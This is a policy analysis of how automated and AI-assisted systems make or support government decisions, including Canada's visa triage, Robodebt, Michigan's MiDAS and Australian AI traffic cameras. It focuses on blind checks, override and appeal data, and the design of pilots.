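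The office also needs a human-only baseline. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed over 80% of appealed denials in both 2019 and 2024, so new software can't explain all of the 2024 figure. The permit office could have officers decide a random 5% of applications without AI. If that group included 500 refusals and applicants appealed 2% of them, the office would have only ten appeals for comparison. It should therefore audit random samples of grants and refusals from both the AI-assisted and human-only groups, and judge the software mainly on those audits.

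Breaking down the reversal rate by group can reveal a difference between groups, but it can also hide one. Suppose the office refuses 1,000 city applicants and 1,000 rural ones, and 100 refusals in each group are wrong. In the city, 50 wrongly refused applicants and 10 correctly refused ones appeal. In the countryside, 10 wrongly refused applicants and 2 correctly refused ones appeal. If every appeal is decided correctly, the reversal rate is 83% for both groups, yet 50 city applicants and 90 rural ones are left with a wrongful refusal. The office therefore also has to publish challenge rates and audit results by group.

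Reversal rates can also make real differences between groups look small. *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (OR Manager, 2025) describes a US study in which low-income households got about 48% of denied claims overturned, against 52% for those earning over $100,000. *Low-income patients face uphill battle when fighting health insurance denials* (Shryock, 2025) reports that the poorer patients also received more denials. The four-point gap therefore understates the difference between the groups.

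Finally, the office should report how long a correction takes, from the refusal to the day the applicant has the permit. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes a WISeR patient in Washington State, a veteran who could not walk because of back pain. He waited three weeks for a denial and another four for the approval of his injection. His case would count as a success in a table of reversals, despite the wait. The office should include open cases in its report, because an average over closed cases leaves out the people who are still waiting. If a fishing season lasts 90 days and a typical reversal takes 100, most applicants who win their appeals will get a permit they can no longer use, even if the appeals process corrects every wrong refusal.

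## AI advice on licences and permits

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software to sort visitor-visa applications since 2018. It lets the software approve part of a routine application but never refuse one. Licensing bodies in New Zealand and the US mostly use AI to help staff search rules or read applications, and they have published less about the results.

### Why a visa is a useful comparison

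A visitor visa works much like a licence. An applicant sends a form and supporting documents, and an officer checks them against a legal test. IRCC divides the test into two parts. Eligibility covers the requirements of the visa itself, such as whether the visitor will leave on time. Admissibility covers security, criminal records and health. A taxi licensing office makes a similar division when it checks a driver's qualifications and criminal record separately.

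Visitor visas differ from Tern's permit in ways that limit the comparison. A visit usually ends within months, whereas Tern's regulator could inspect the yard for years and add conditions or revoke the permit. A visa officer must also predict what a person will do, while Tern's case depended on a wall that anyone could go and see. IRCC gets more feedback than a permit office because it tracks visitors who break the rules after arriving. But it keeps its sorting rules secret to prevent fraud, so applicants can't check them the way Tern could check the six-metre minimum.

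### The first pilot

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the pilot. Nalbandian approached 198 staff of IRCC and Canada's refugee tribunal, and about 22 agreed to an interview. The pilot covered online applications from China and India. IRCC chose visitor visas because many cases were simple, the volume was high, the files contained plenty of structured data, and a refusal seemed less serious than in other immigration programmes. Nalbandian points out that a refusal would not seem less serious to someone trying to visit a dying relative.

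IRCC's data team built hundreds of models and compared their performance. Nalbandian writes that the team trained the models on approved applications from 2015 to 2017. The data probably included refusals too, since a model can't learn to distinguish approvals from refusals using approvals alone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body, mentions refusals as a small group in the data.

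The Council reviewed the method in 2018, before launch, and called it excellent. It suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of if-then questions, because staff could explain its results. Nalbandian objects that the review amounted to the government assessing itself. The review also mainly examined the modelling rather than how officers would work with the results. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which came a year after the review.

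From the start of the pilot, the software approved the eligibility of simple applications itself rather than advising officers, and IRCC limited the risk by restricting the pilot to two countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, from the law blog Meurrens on Immigration, dates a first trial in China to 2017, a year earlier than the department does, but in its account, too, the software approved low-risk applications automatically. Neither account mentions an earlier period in which officers received recommendations and made the eligibility decisions themselves.

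In January 2022, IRCC updated both models and added a third for applicants from all other countries. By then the software had sorted more than a million applications (IRCC, 2022).

### What the software can approve

Rules written by experienced officers first pick out applications that need a person's attention, such as one that suggests a criminal record or one for a child travelling alone, who needs a consent letter. Rules that the model learned from past cases then sort the remaining applications into three tiers.

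Tier 1 holds the simplest files, such as those of returning visitors with a good travel history, and the software approves eligibility for these. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3, and for the files that the first set of rules removed. An officer then checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision.

An officer still reviews each Tier 1 visa application, but mostly for admissibility rather than eligibility. Officers can overturn a Tier 1 approval, but Nalbandian reports that IRCC told them not to revisit eligibility unless new information came up while they were checking admissibility or the passport. Under that instruction, the override rate would be low even if many approvals were wrong. IRCC logs overrides, but Das and colleagues note that many of the supporting records are not public.

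Only an officer can refuse an application. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, repeats that no automated tool may refuse one or recommend a refusal. This limit appears to be department policy and not a legal requirement, because the immigration statute allows an automated system to make "a decision or determination". In *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions* (2022), a brief to Parliament, the immigration lawyer Bellissimo complained that the statute gives this power without setting out its limits. A later government could extend the software to refusals without asking Parliament for new powers, although it would have to reassess the system's impact.

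IRCC also named a director general as the decision-maker of record for every automated eligibility approval. That settles who is accountable, but the director general approved the rules, not the individual files.

### The daily blind check

Nalbandian reports that each day IRCC sent 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers who did not know that the software had approved them. The officers decided eligibility in the usual way, and their decisions matched the software's in 99% of cases from the launch until February 2020. Nalbandian cites no document for either figure. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) confirms that the department sends "a certain percentage" of approvals for full human review but does not give the percentage.

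This is a better check than any other licensing body covered here has described. It uses current cases, continues after launch, and hides the software's answer from the officer. The 99% figure is also good evidence that the software can pick out simple files. IRCC's *PACP* (2023) reports that the department approved 70% of all visitor-visa applications in 2018, so officers would have approved far fewer than 99% of a random sample, unless the approval rate for China and India was unusually high.

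Rechecking a tenth of approvals still leaves some errors in place. If the software approved 100,000 files in a year, officers would recheck 10,000 and disagree with about 100 approvals. The other 90,000 would include around 900 files that an officer would have refused, and most of those applicants would probably get their visas. Some of the 900 might deserve them, because the check compares the software with one ordinary officer, and a second officer might agree with the software. Senior officers could settle which was right by making reference decisions on the 100 disagreements.

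The third model is also harder to check because it covers so many countries. Suppose its blind check includes 5,000 files from 150 countries, or about 33 per country. Even if officers agreed with all 33 approvals from one country, they might still refuse up to about 9% of all the software's approvals there. IRCC would need to combine several years of data, or group similar countries, to learn whether the model works equally well for all of them.

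The blind check also can't detect wrongful refusals, because it samples only files that the software approved. A department official told a parliamentary committee that IRCC checks the quality of officers' decisions every year (openparliament.ca). If those checks include a random sample of refusals, they would be the best available evidence on how applicants in the other tiers fare.

### Officers who receive the remaining files

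Removing simple approvals from the queue raises the refusal rate among the files officers still review. In 2019, IRCC refused 36% of visitor-visa applications. If the software had approved the eligibility of 40% of all applicants, and all of them had received visas, officers would have refused 60% of the rest. The actual share in Tier 1 is not public, and the pilot then covered only part of the caseload, but the example shows that refusal can become the normal outcome in the remaining queue.

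IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. For visitor records, which extend the stay of people already in Canada, IRCC also tells officers that they approve most of the files the software passes to them. That is plausible, since 91% of all visitor record applications succeeded in 2019. Even if half had been routine and approved automatically, officers would have refused only 18% of the rest. Officers may not approve most of the visitor visa files they receive this way.

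The department has tried two ways of limiting the software's influence on officers. In the visitor-visa system, officers do not learn the sorting rules or the system's analysis of a file, according to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues studied. In the system for work permits inside Canada, officers get a spreadsheet that shows which group the software sorted each application into and lists key facts from the file. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers that system, lists training and a user manual as safeguards against automation bias. According to the manual, the groups are administrative and provide no guidance on risk.

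Hiding the result from officers is probably safer than asking them to ignore it. IRCC could test this by leaving the result off a random half of the work-permit spreadsheets and comparing refusal rates. If officers refused more of the "complex" files when they could see the label, the manual's instruction to ignore it would not be working.

### How IRCC assessed the harm

IRCC rated both systems at Level II, moderate impact, a level at which the Directive would let the software decide alone. Das and colleagues found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visitor-visa questionnaire ask for a long written answer. In that questionnaire, IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only approves applications.

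The work-permit assessment takes this reasoning further. It describes the stakes of the decisions as very high, but states that the tools cause no negative impacts because they cannot refuse or recommend refusal. This is too generous, because sorting affects how long people wait and which officer reads their file. If the rules favour people who have travelled before, a first-time visitor with an equally good case may wait longer. She might still wait less than she would have without the software, because officers no longer spend time on routine files. Waiting times for the two groups would settle the matter, but the assessment gives none.

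Applicants can rarely tell what happened to their file. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people whom IRCC refused or delayed often don't know whether automated sorting played a part. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five online forums on Canadian immigration, about 5% of them on visitor visas. In one post, a traveller described a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover and had reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of his trip. Other users could only guess what an officer would have accepted.

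Such posts don't show how often refusals are wrong, because forum users are not a random sample and people with problems are more likely to post. They also help explain why appeal figures would be hard to use here. A refused visitor can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but the court normally considers only whether the decision was reasonable. If it wasn't, the court sends the application to another officer. Many people will find it cheaper to apply again. If the new application succeeds, the applicant gets a visa and IRCC records no reversal, even if the first refusal was a mistake.

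Bellissimo asked for a law requiring the government to disclose each system's error rates, including false positives and false negatives. For visitor visas, IRCC could begin by publishing each model's blind-check results and the number of approvals that officers overturned, neither of which would reveal the secret rules.

### More and less automation in the same department

IRCC automates more of the process for electronic travel authorisations, which most visitors who don't need a visa must get before flying to Canada. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a system that approves some of these applications from start to finish, using rules written by officers. IRCC granted about 3.9 million authorisations in 2019 and refused 1% of applications. The system is one of IRCC's most fully automated, but it is also one of those the public can learn least about, because it is older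 than the requirement for impact assessments and IRCC did not have to complete one.

A tool introduced in 2023 looks for fraud by learning patterns from cases in which officers confirmed that applicants had misused a programme. IRCC uses those patterns to choose new applications for extra checks. The results do not go directly to the officers who decide the cases, which reduces the risk that applicants will be refused for resembling people who misused a programme. But flagged applicants still face more scrutiny and perhaps a longer wait, so IRCC's claim that its tools mostly help applicants does not fit this tool well.

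IRCC bars staff from using generative AI to support decisions on applications. In early 2026 it gave employees an internal chatbot that can write, edit and summarise. Keeping the chatbot out of visa decisions therefore depends partly on officers not using it to summarise long files.

### New Zealand's search assistant

New Zealand's Department of Conservation decides who gets a concession, which is permission to run a business, such as guided walks, on public conservation land. Its advisers have to apply plans and policies that often run to hundreds of pages, and many are scanned documents that are hard to search.

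An adviser can now type a question in plain language into an assistant built by MakerTech and get an answer with citations to the official documents. The assistant does not recommend whether to grant a concession, so it has no override rate. The adviser or another authorised person makes the decision.

The Ministry for Regulation reports that staff find the assistant, in use since June 2025, helps newer advisers handle complex applications. But only about 30 of the 80 to 100 potential users return to it, and those who kept using it are likely to think better of it than those who tried it and stopped.

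The citations don't help if the assistant misses a rule, and a new adviser is the least likely to notice. The department could test for this by having senior advisers list the relevant rules for 100 past applications, then counting how many the assistant finds. The department should also count how many a new adviser finds in the same amount of time without the assistant. If the adviser misses 20 rules and the assistant misses 10, the assistant helps despite its errors.

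### Drone waivers in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants waivers to drone operators who want to fly outside its standard limits. In June 2025, a presidential order gave the agency 120 days to start deploying AI to help review these applications. An FAA notice from March 2025 had already set interim rules for generative AI. Evans's commentary for the drone industry, *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing*, says the notice requires staff to check AI output for validity, accuracy and completeness, and bars them from citing AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. FAA notices are temporary, so another document may since have replaced this one.

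Evans describes two uses. In one, a purpose-built tool compares an application with set criteria. In the other, an inspector asks a general tool to analyse an application against the regulations. The second is harder to test, because two inspectors may ask different questions about similar applications and get different answers. Evans also worries that a model trained on past approvals will favour familiar operations over new ones.

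Evans gives no error rates, override rates or times per application, so the value of the required review is unclear. The ban on citing AI rightly prevents an inspector from refusing a waiver because "the AI said so", but it could also make the AI's influence harder to trace, since an inspector could adopt the AI's argument as her own and leave no sign of it in her reasons. To trace that influence, the agency would need to keep the prompt and the output with the file.

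Some of the promised improvement may not need AI. Evans, citing FAA data, writes that many waiver applications contain two sentences or fewer. A form that required applicants to describe the flight, the risks and the safety measures could prevent many of these applications from failing.

### Nuclear licences and building plans

In July 2025, Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that they would use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that nuclear developers submit for permits and licences. This project helps the applicant instead of the regulator, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still makes the decision. If the software omits a hazard from a report, the Commission's staff may have to notice that it is missing, much like an officer who reads only a summary.

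AI can also check building plans before an official sees them. In April 2025, California's governor announced software from Archistar for people rebuilding after the Los Angeles fires. It compares plans with local zoning and building codes so that owners can correct problems before they apply. A false alarm could lead an owner to redesign unnecessarily, and she would have no refusal to appeal. If the software misses a fault, staff may still catch it in the official plan check, provided they examine plans the software has passed as carefully as others.

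### What each system has measured

| System | AI's task | Who decides | Stage before wider use | Override data | Appeal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, visitor visas | Sort files; approve eligibility of routine ones | Officer makes every final decision | Automated approvals for two countries | Logged; no public count | Court review of refusals; no figures by tier |
| Canada, work permits | Sort files; approve eligibility of routine ones | Officer makes every final decision | No advisory stage described | Agreement monitored; no figure in the assessment | Court review of refusals; no figures by group |
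| New Zealand, concessions | Find rules and cite them | Authorised staff | Small group of users | None possible, as it makes no recommendation | None linked to the tool |
| US, drone waivers | Compare applications with criteria or rules | FAA staff | None described by Evans | None given by Evans | None given by Evans |
| US, nuclear applications | Help write the application | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Development with a national laboratory | None possible before filing | None possible before filing |
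| Los Angeles, building plans | Check plans before filing | Local officials | Offered first to fire survivors | None possible before filing | None possible before filing |

The main benefit Canada has published is speed. IRCC reports that the software makes eligibility assessments 87% faster for routine files. The time saved across all applications is smaller. Suppose that 1,000 applications take 20 minutes each, half of that on eligibility, and that 30% of them are routine. If "87% faster" means that a routine eligibility assessment takes 1.3 minutes instead of ten, the software saves 2,610 of 20,000 minutes, or 13%. Blind checks on a tenth of the routine files would reduce the saving to about 12%.

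That could still be worthwhile. IRCC spent about C$15 million on advanced analytics over five years. Even if all of it went to sorting visa applications, that is less than C$15 for each of the more than one million sorted. But the figure for officers' speed doesn't measure accuracy, and a faster process can issue the same wrong refusals sooner.

The software could also improve decisions if managers let officers spend the time it saves on difficult files. IRCC could have tested this in 2022 by sending a random half of applications from the newly added countries through the software for a few months and assigning the two halves to separate teams of officers. It could then have compared the decisions on a sample of difficult files from each half with reference decisions.

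## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Unlike Canada's visa software, two older benefits systems automated adverse decisions. Australia's Robodebt issued debts to people who had received welfare payments, and Michigan's MiDAS accused unemployed workers of fraud. Both ran mainly on fixed, human-written rules rather than modern AI. Sheehy and Ng, in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, call Robodebt an AI system, but they also class welfare data-matching as deterministic, meaning pre-programmed rules fix the output for each input. Both agencies removed checks that their officers used to make.

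### How averaging created a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported those earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, while employers reported annual earnings to the tax office. Robodebt compared the two. If a recipient did not explain a difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment the employer had given, which was often the whole financial year.

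Take an invented student, Leila, who works for ten fortnights at A$1,300 each and then studies for 16 fortnights on a benefit. While studying, she truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get A$500 a fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. The software then concludes that Centrelink overpaid her in all 16 fortnights:

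(500 − 150) × 0.5 × 16 = A$2,800

With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill comes to A$3,080, although Leila owes nothing. The sum would be right for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight and hid it, but no one could tell that person from Leila using only an annual total. Austaxpolicy points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Officers rarely used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

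### The checks that disappeared

Before 2015, officers reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the largest and those most likely to involve overpayments, according to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023). An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. In Leila's case, those records would have shown ten fortnights of work and no debt.

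Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. It reversed the burden of proof by making recipients disprove the debt. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation. A recipient who logged on and truthfully confirmed the annual total could also trigger income averaging without warning and end up with a debt.

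The department usually used averaging, though it defended the method as a last resort for people who did not provide their own figures. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### What the pilot tested

The department had good evidence against averaging before it ran any pilot. In 2014, its own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated manually, as the Attorney-General's Department reports. The summary does not give the size of the differences, so some may have been small. Even so, averaging failed what was close to a shadow test against reference decisions.

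The pilot in May and June 2015 covered 1,000 recipients and then another 1,600. Staff carried out the process by hand while developers built the online platform, and used the tax office figure when a recipient did not reply. About 60% of recipients did not reply, far more than was assumed in the budget. At that rate, roughly 520,000 of the 866,857 planned reviews would have gone unanswered.

This should have stopped or at least delayed the scheme. But the budget proposal had already set a start date of 1 July 2015, and the manual programme began on that day. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but they learned by email in November that it would not go to her.

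The pilot could show how many people replied but not whether the debts were right, because nobody obtained payslips for those who didn't reply. The Commission found that the department had not properly evaluated the pilot or the manual programme before the full online launch in September 2016. The launch expanded the scheme from a trial stage of around 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Nobody had tested the screens with users. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that user testing and a more gradual launch could have reduced many of these problems, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017).

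The department then said that 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had resulted in a debt, and critics called the other 20% its errors. Neither figure accounted for errors in the debts themselves, even though most were calculated by averaging income.

In February 2017, the department restored a manual step before any averaging, but it still used averaging in between 52% and 66% of debts in each of the next three financial years. An officer who divides Leila's A$13,000 by 26 gets the same A$500 as the software, so the manual step did little good while the rule stayed the same. Officers did more good when they questioned the rule. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her managers in early 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate a debt, and took her concerns to the head of the department a year later.

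### The tribunal rulings

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set aside debts based on averaging in 2016 and 2017. One ruled on 8 March 2017 that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The department did not appeal. It followed the tribunal's orders in the individual cases, usually by getting other evidence of income, and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn that it had rejected the method.

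Few people challenged the debts early on. SBS's *$24m of $300m Centrelink debts collected* reports more than 133,000 automated debts in the second half of 2016. By 28 February 2017, 106 people had applied to the tribunal over such debts that financial year, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). That is about eight applications for every 10,000 debts, too few to show how many of the other debts were wrong.

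The count was low partly because it was taken too early. Recipients had to seek an internal review first, and a tribunal source told The Guardian that cases would take at least six to eight months to arrive. To appeal, people also had to understand a debt that nobody had explained to them. The tribunal set aside or varied 40% of the 2,699 Centrelink debt decisions appealed in the year to March 2017, but this figure is also a poor guide to averaging, because most of those debts were probably older than Robodebt and some of the changes waived valid debts for hardship.

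The reasons for a ruling can matter far more than the number of rulings. If a tribunal finds that Leila's payslips contradict the average, it corrects one debt, but a finding that an average cannot prove what anyone earned in a given fortnight casts doubt on every debt calculated that way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify such rulings and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

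### How Robodebt ended

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the welfare statute, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with it. The Cabinet proposal left out averaging and stated that income assessment would not change. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 advice and then explained it away. The Ombudsman reported that the system produced accurate debts from the available information, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

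The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and Mark Withnell had misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred.

Court cases eventually forced a change. When Ms Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. That September, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages. The Federal Court declared in a second case, *Amato*, that such an average could not prove a debt.

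The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. According to the Commission's overview, the government also wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion, but Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives that figure for repayments and write-offs combined. Carney, a legal scholar who had ruled against the department as a tribunal member, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government settled a class action in 2020 and agreed to a further settlement, costing A$548.5 million, in 2025, which brings Carney's total to A$2.4 billion. The Commission also heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme.

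### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. A federal appeals court summarized the plaintiffs' account of the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software looked for conflicts between workers' claims and employers' records, and it could spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks. It then sent a questionnaire to the worker's online account, which people who no longer claimed benefits had little reason to check. If a worker did not answer within ten days, the system automatically determined that the worker had committed fraud.

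Suppose a worker earns $800 a week for ten weeks, loses his job, and claims $300 a week in benefits for the last three weeks of the quarter. Spreading his $8,000 over all 13 weeks gives $615 a week, which makes it look as if he worked while claiming. The agency could demand the $900 back plus a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $4,500, and take it from his wages and tax refunds.

The fraud accusations under MiDAS were more serious than the usual accusations under Robodebt. Fraud requires intent, but a worker can be overpaid through an honest mistake. A mismatch in the records or an unanswered questionnaire doesn't show what the worker intended.

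The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and released these results in 2017.

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

An earlier, often quoted figure of 93% came from a first review of 22,427 automated findings. In all these figures, a finding counts as wrong if the agency no longer considered the case fraud, though some of the workers may still have been overpaid.

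### What Michigan's figures say about human review

Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often, which is consistent with staff catching many of the software's errors. But the agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random, and "some" involvement could mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks. The review also covered only findings of fraud, so the figures leave out accusations that staff dropped.

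Two very different offices could therefore have produced the 44%. Suppose each route receives 1,000 flagged claims, of which 150 involve real fraud. The software confirms all 1,000, so 850 of its findings, or 85%, are wrong. Staff confirm the 150 real frauds and drop 732 of the 850 false flags, which leaves 118 wrong findings out of 268, or 44%. These staff would have corrected 86% of the software's errors.

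Now suppose staff receive stronger cases, perhaps because the software sends them the workers who replied. Of their 1,000 flags, 560 involve real fraud, and staff approve all 1,000 without reading them. As before, 44% of their findings are wrong, but these staff have corrected no errors. To tell these offices apart, the agency would have needed to assign flags to staff at random and record which ones they dropped.

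Under either explanation, staff took part in almost 10,000 false accusations. This matters for Sheehy and Ng's proposal for approve-only automation because the person reviewing a fraud finding would need to gather evidence of intent, which Michigan's staff evidently often did not have or did not use. State law now forbids the agency to find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional, which is a stricter duty than taking part.

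The agency had refunded about $21 million by August 2017. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed to settle the case for $20 million a few months later.

### What an advisory pilot could have found

| Type of failure | Robodebt | MiDAS | Would an advisory pilot find it? |
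|---|---|---|---|
| Law | An annual average cannot prove fortnightly income | A mismatch or silence cannot prove intent | Only if someone asks the legal question |
| Data | Vague employment periods, duplicated earnings | Quarterly earnings spread over weeks without work | Yes, if officers obtain pay records |
| Process | Old addresses, unexplained debts, recipients had to disprove them | Questionnaires in accounts that people no longer checked | Yes, if staff trace the people who don't reply |
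| Oversight | Managers withheld the pilot brief and ignored rulings | Automated findings continued for almost two years | No |

The data failures would have been easy to find. If 95% of averaged debts were wrong, officers who checked 20 random files against payslips would expect to find about 19 wrong debts. But they would have needed time to contact employers, and the promised savings depended on removing that step. A pilot that timed the work would have shown how much it cost to establish a debt accurately. The pilot also had to sample the whole backlog, because the old reviews had concentrated on the largest discrepancies. Those reviews had probably already found most of the money, so their results would overstate what the remaining files could yield.

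The main failure of process was visible in the 2015 pilot, where 60% of people did not reply. The pilot could also have included tracing 100 of these roughly 1,560 people and working out what they actually owed. In Michigan, a similar check would have shown whether accused workers had opened the questionnaire.

A pilot is a poor way to find a legal failure, because everyone who sets the reference decisions may make the same mistake. If senior officers had followed the department's view of averaging, they would also have calculated a debt of A$2,800 for Leila, and the software would have scored 100%. Using her payslips would have shown that she owed nothing, but not whether the statute allowed averaging for anyone else. Lawyers at Social Services had addressed that question in 2014 without a pilot.

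Managers can ignore a pilot's results. Robodebt's managers continued the scheme even though they had the 95% figure, the 60% figure and the tribunal rulings. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions and considering an outside body to audit them. Carney thinks Australia's reforms since then have restored adequate ways to correct individual decisions but neglected harm that a system causes to many people at once.

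## AI traffic-camera fines in Australia

Australian states use roadside cameras with image-recognition software to fine drivers for holding a phone or for having anyone in the car without a properly worn seatbelt. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, these programmes photograph every alleged offence, and a person looks at the photograph before a fine goes out. Auditors in Queensland and Victoria have published how many cases get through each stage.

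### From photograph to fine

The software checks every photograph. The table shows what happens next, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026) and the Western Australian (WA) Government's *Safety cameras* page for drivers.

| Step | Queensland | Victoria | Western Australia |
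|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds no offence | Photo goes no further | System deletes the image | System deletes the image |
| AI flags a possible offence | A contractor's employee checks the photo | Contractor's staff check it in three rounds; in the last, two people judge it separately | At least two people review it independently |
| Decision to fine | Two officials at the state revenue office | Victoria Police | Follows that review; the transport department handles the notice |
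| Driver contests the fine | Court | Court | Transport department review, or court |

The software decides alone only when it clears a driver, so this is a form of approve-only automation. When it flags someone, the process resembles advisory mode.

Human reviewers can check the advice more easily than an officer can check a risk score, because they can look for the phone in the photograph. Some photographs are still ambiguous. Victoria's contractor, Jenoptik, gave the auditors a picture of a wallet that could pass for a phone. Its staff can reject an image if they are unsure. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, the defence lawyer Avinash Singh says the software has also flagged glasses cases and battery packs. He gives no figures, and he earns his living from drivers who dispute fines, but he is right that drivers cannot verify how thoroughly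 anyone reviewed their photograph. If a driver contests a phone fine in court, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows a phone.

### Queensland's figures for 2024

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage | Share of all AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | | 100% |
| Contractor's reviews | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Officials' reviews | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
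| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

The AI can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seatbelt, so these figures are not counts of cars. The fines include some that the state later withdrew.

The contractor's staff discarded about 2.56 million of the 2.7 million cases they reviewed, or 95%. Officials then rejected about 23,000 of the remaining 137,000, or 17%. If Queensland had fined drivers in all 2.7 million cases, it would have issued almost 24 times as many fines.

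The software is still useful. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the high number of reviews lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. The software also makes human review feasible. At ten seconds per case, the contractor's 2.7 million reviews would take 7,500 hours. Reviewing all 208.4 million cases would take about 579,000 hours, the work of more than 350 full-time staff for a year.

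Automation bias is probably a bigger risk for the officials than for the contractor's staff. The contractor's staff reject 19 cases out of 20, so they have little reason to assume that a flag is right. Officials confirm about five referrals out of six, so an official who approved everything without looking would not stand out much. Their 17% rejection rate shows that they sometimes disagree with the contractor, but not how many bad referrals they miss. If the 23,000 referrals they rejected were only half of the bad ones, then another 23,000 drivers were wrongly fined, a fifth of all those fined.

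Queensland's transport department checks each week whether the AI's results match human assessments, but the auditors' report gives no error rate from these checks. Senior officials could estimate an error rate for the fines by deciding a random sample of cases themselves and comparing the results. The auditors also found that the department had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required since September 2024.

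New South Wales seems to drop a similar share of cases at the last stage. According to a press figure, 85,328 flagged seatbelt cases in the state led to 72,104 fines, or 84.5%. If raw AI flags there are as unreliable as Queensland's, the 85,328 cases must already have passed an earlier human check. Comparing 84.5% with the 4% of Queensland's AI-flagged cases that ended in a fine would then wrongly suggest that the New South Wales software is about 20 times as accurate.

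### Offences the software missed

Nobody in Queensland's review process looked at the other 205.7 million assessments, so the published figures don't show how many offences the AI missed. If it missed an offence in one of every 10,000 of these assessments, it missed about 20,600, and the programme caught roughly 85% of all offences. At one in every 1,000, it missed about 206,000, and the programme caught 36%.

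To find out how often the AI misses offences, people would have to examine a random sample of the photographs it cleared. If they found no offences in 30,000 photographs, they could put the miss rate below about one in 10,000. Checking that many at ten seconds each would take about 83 hours.

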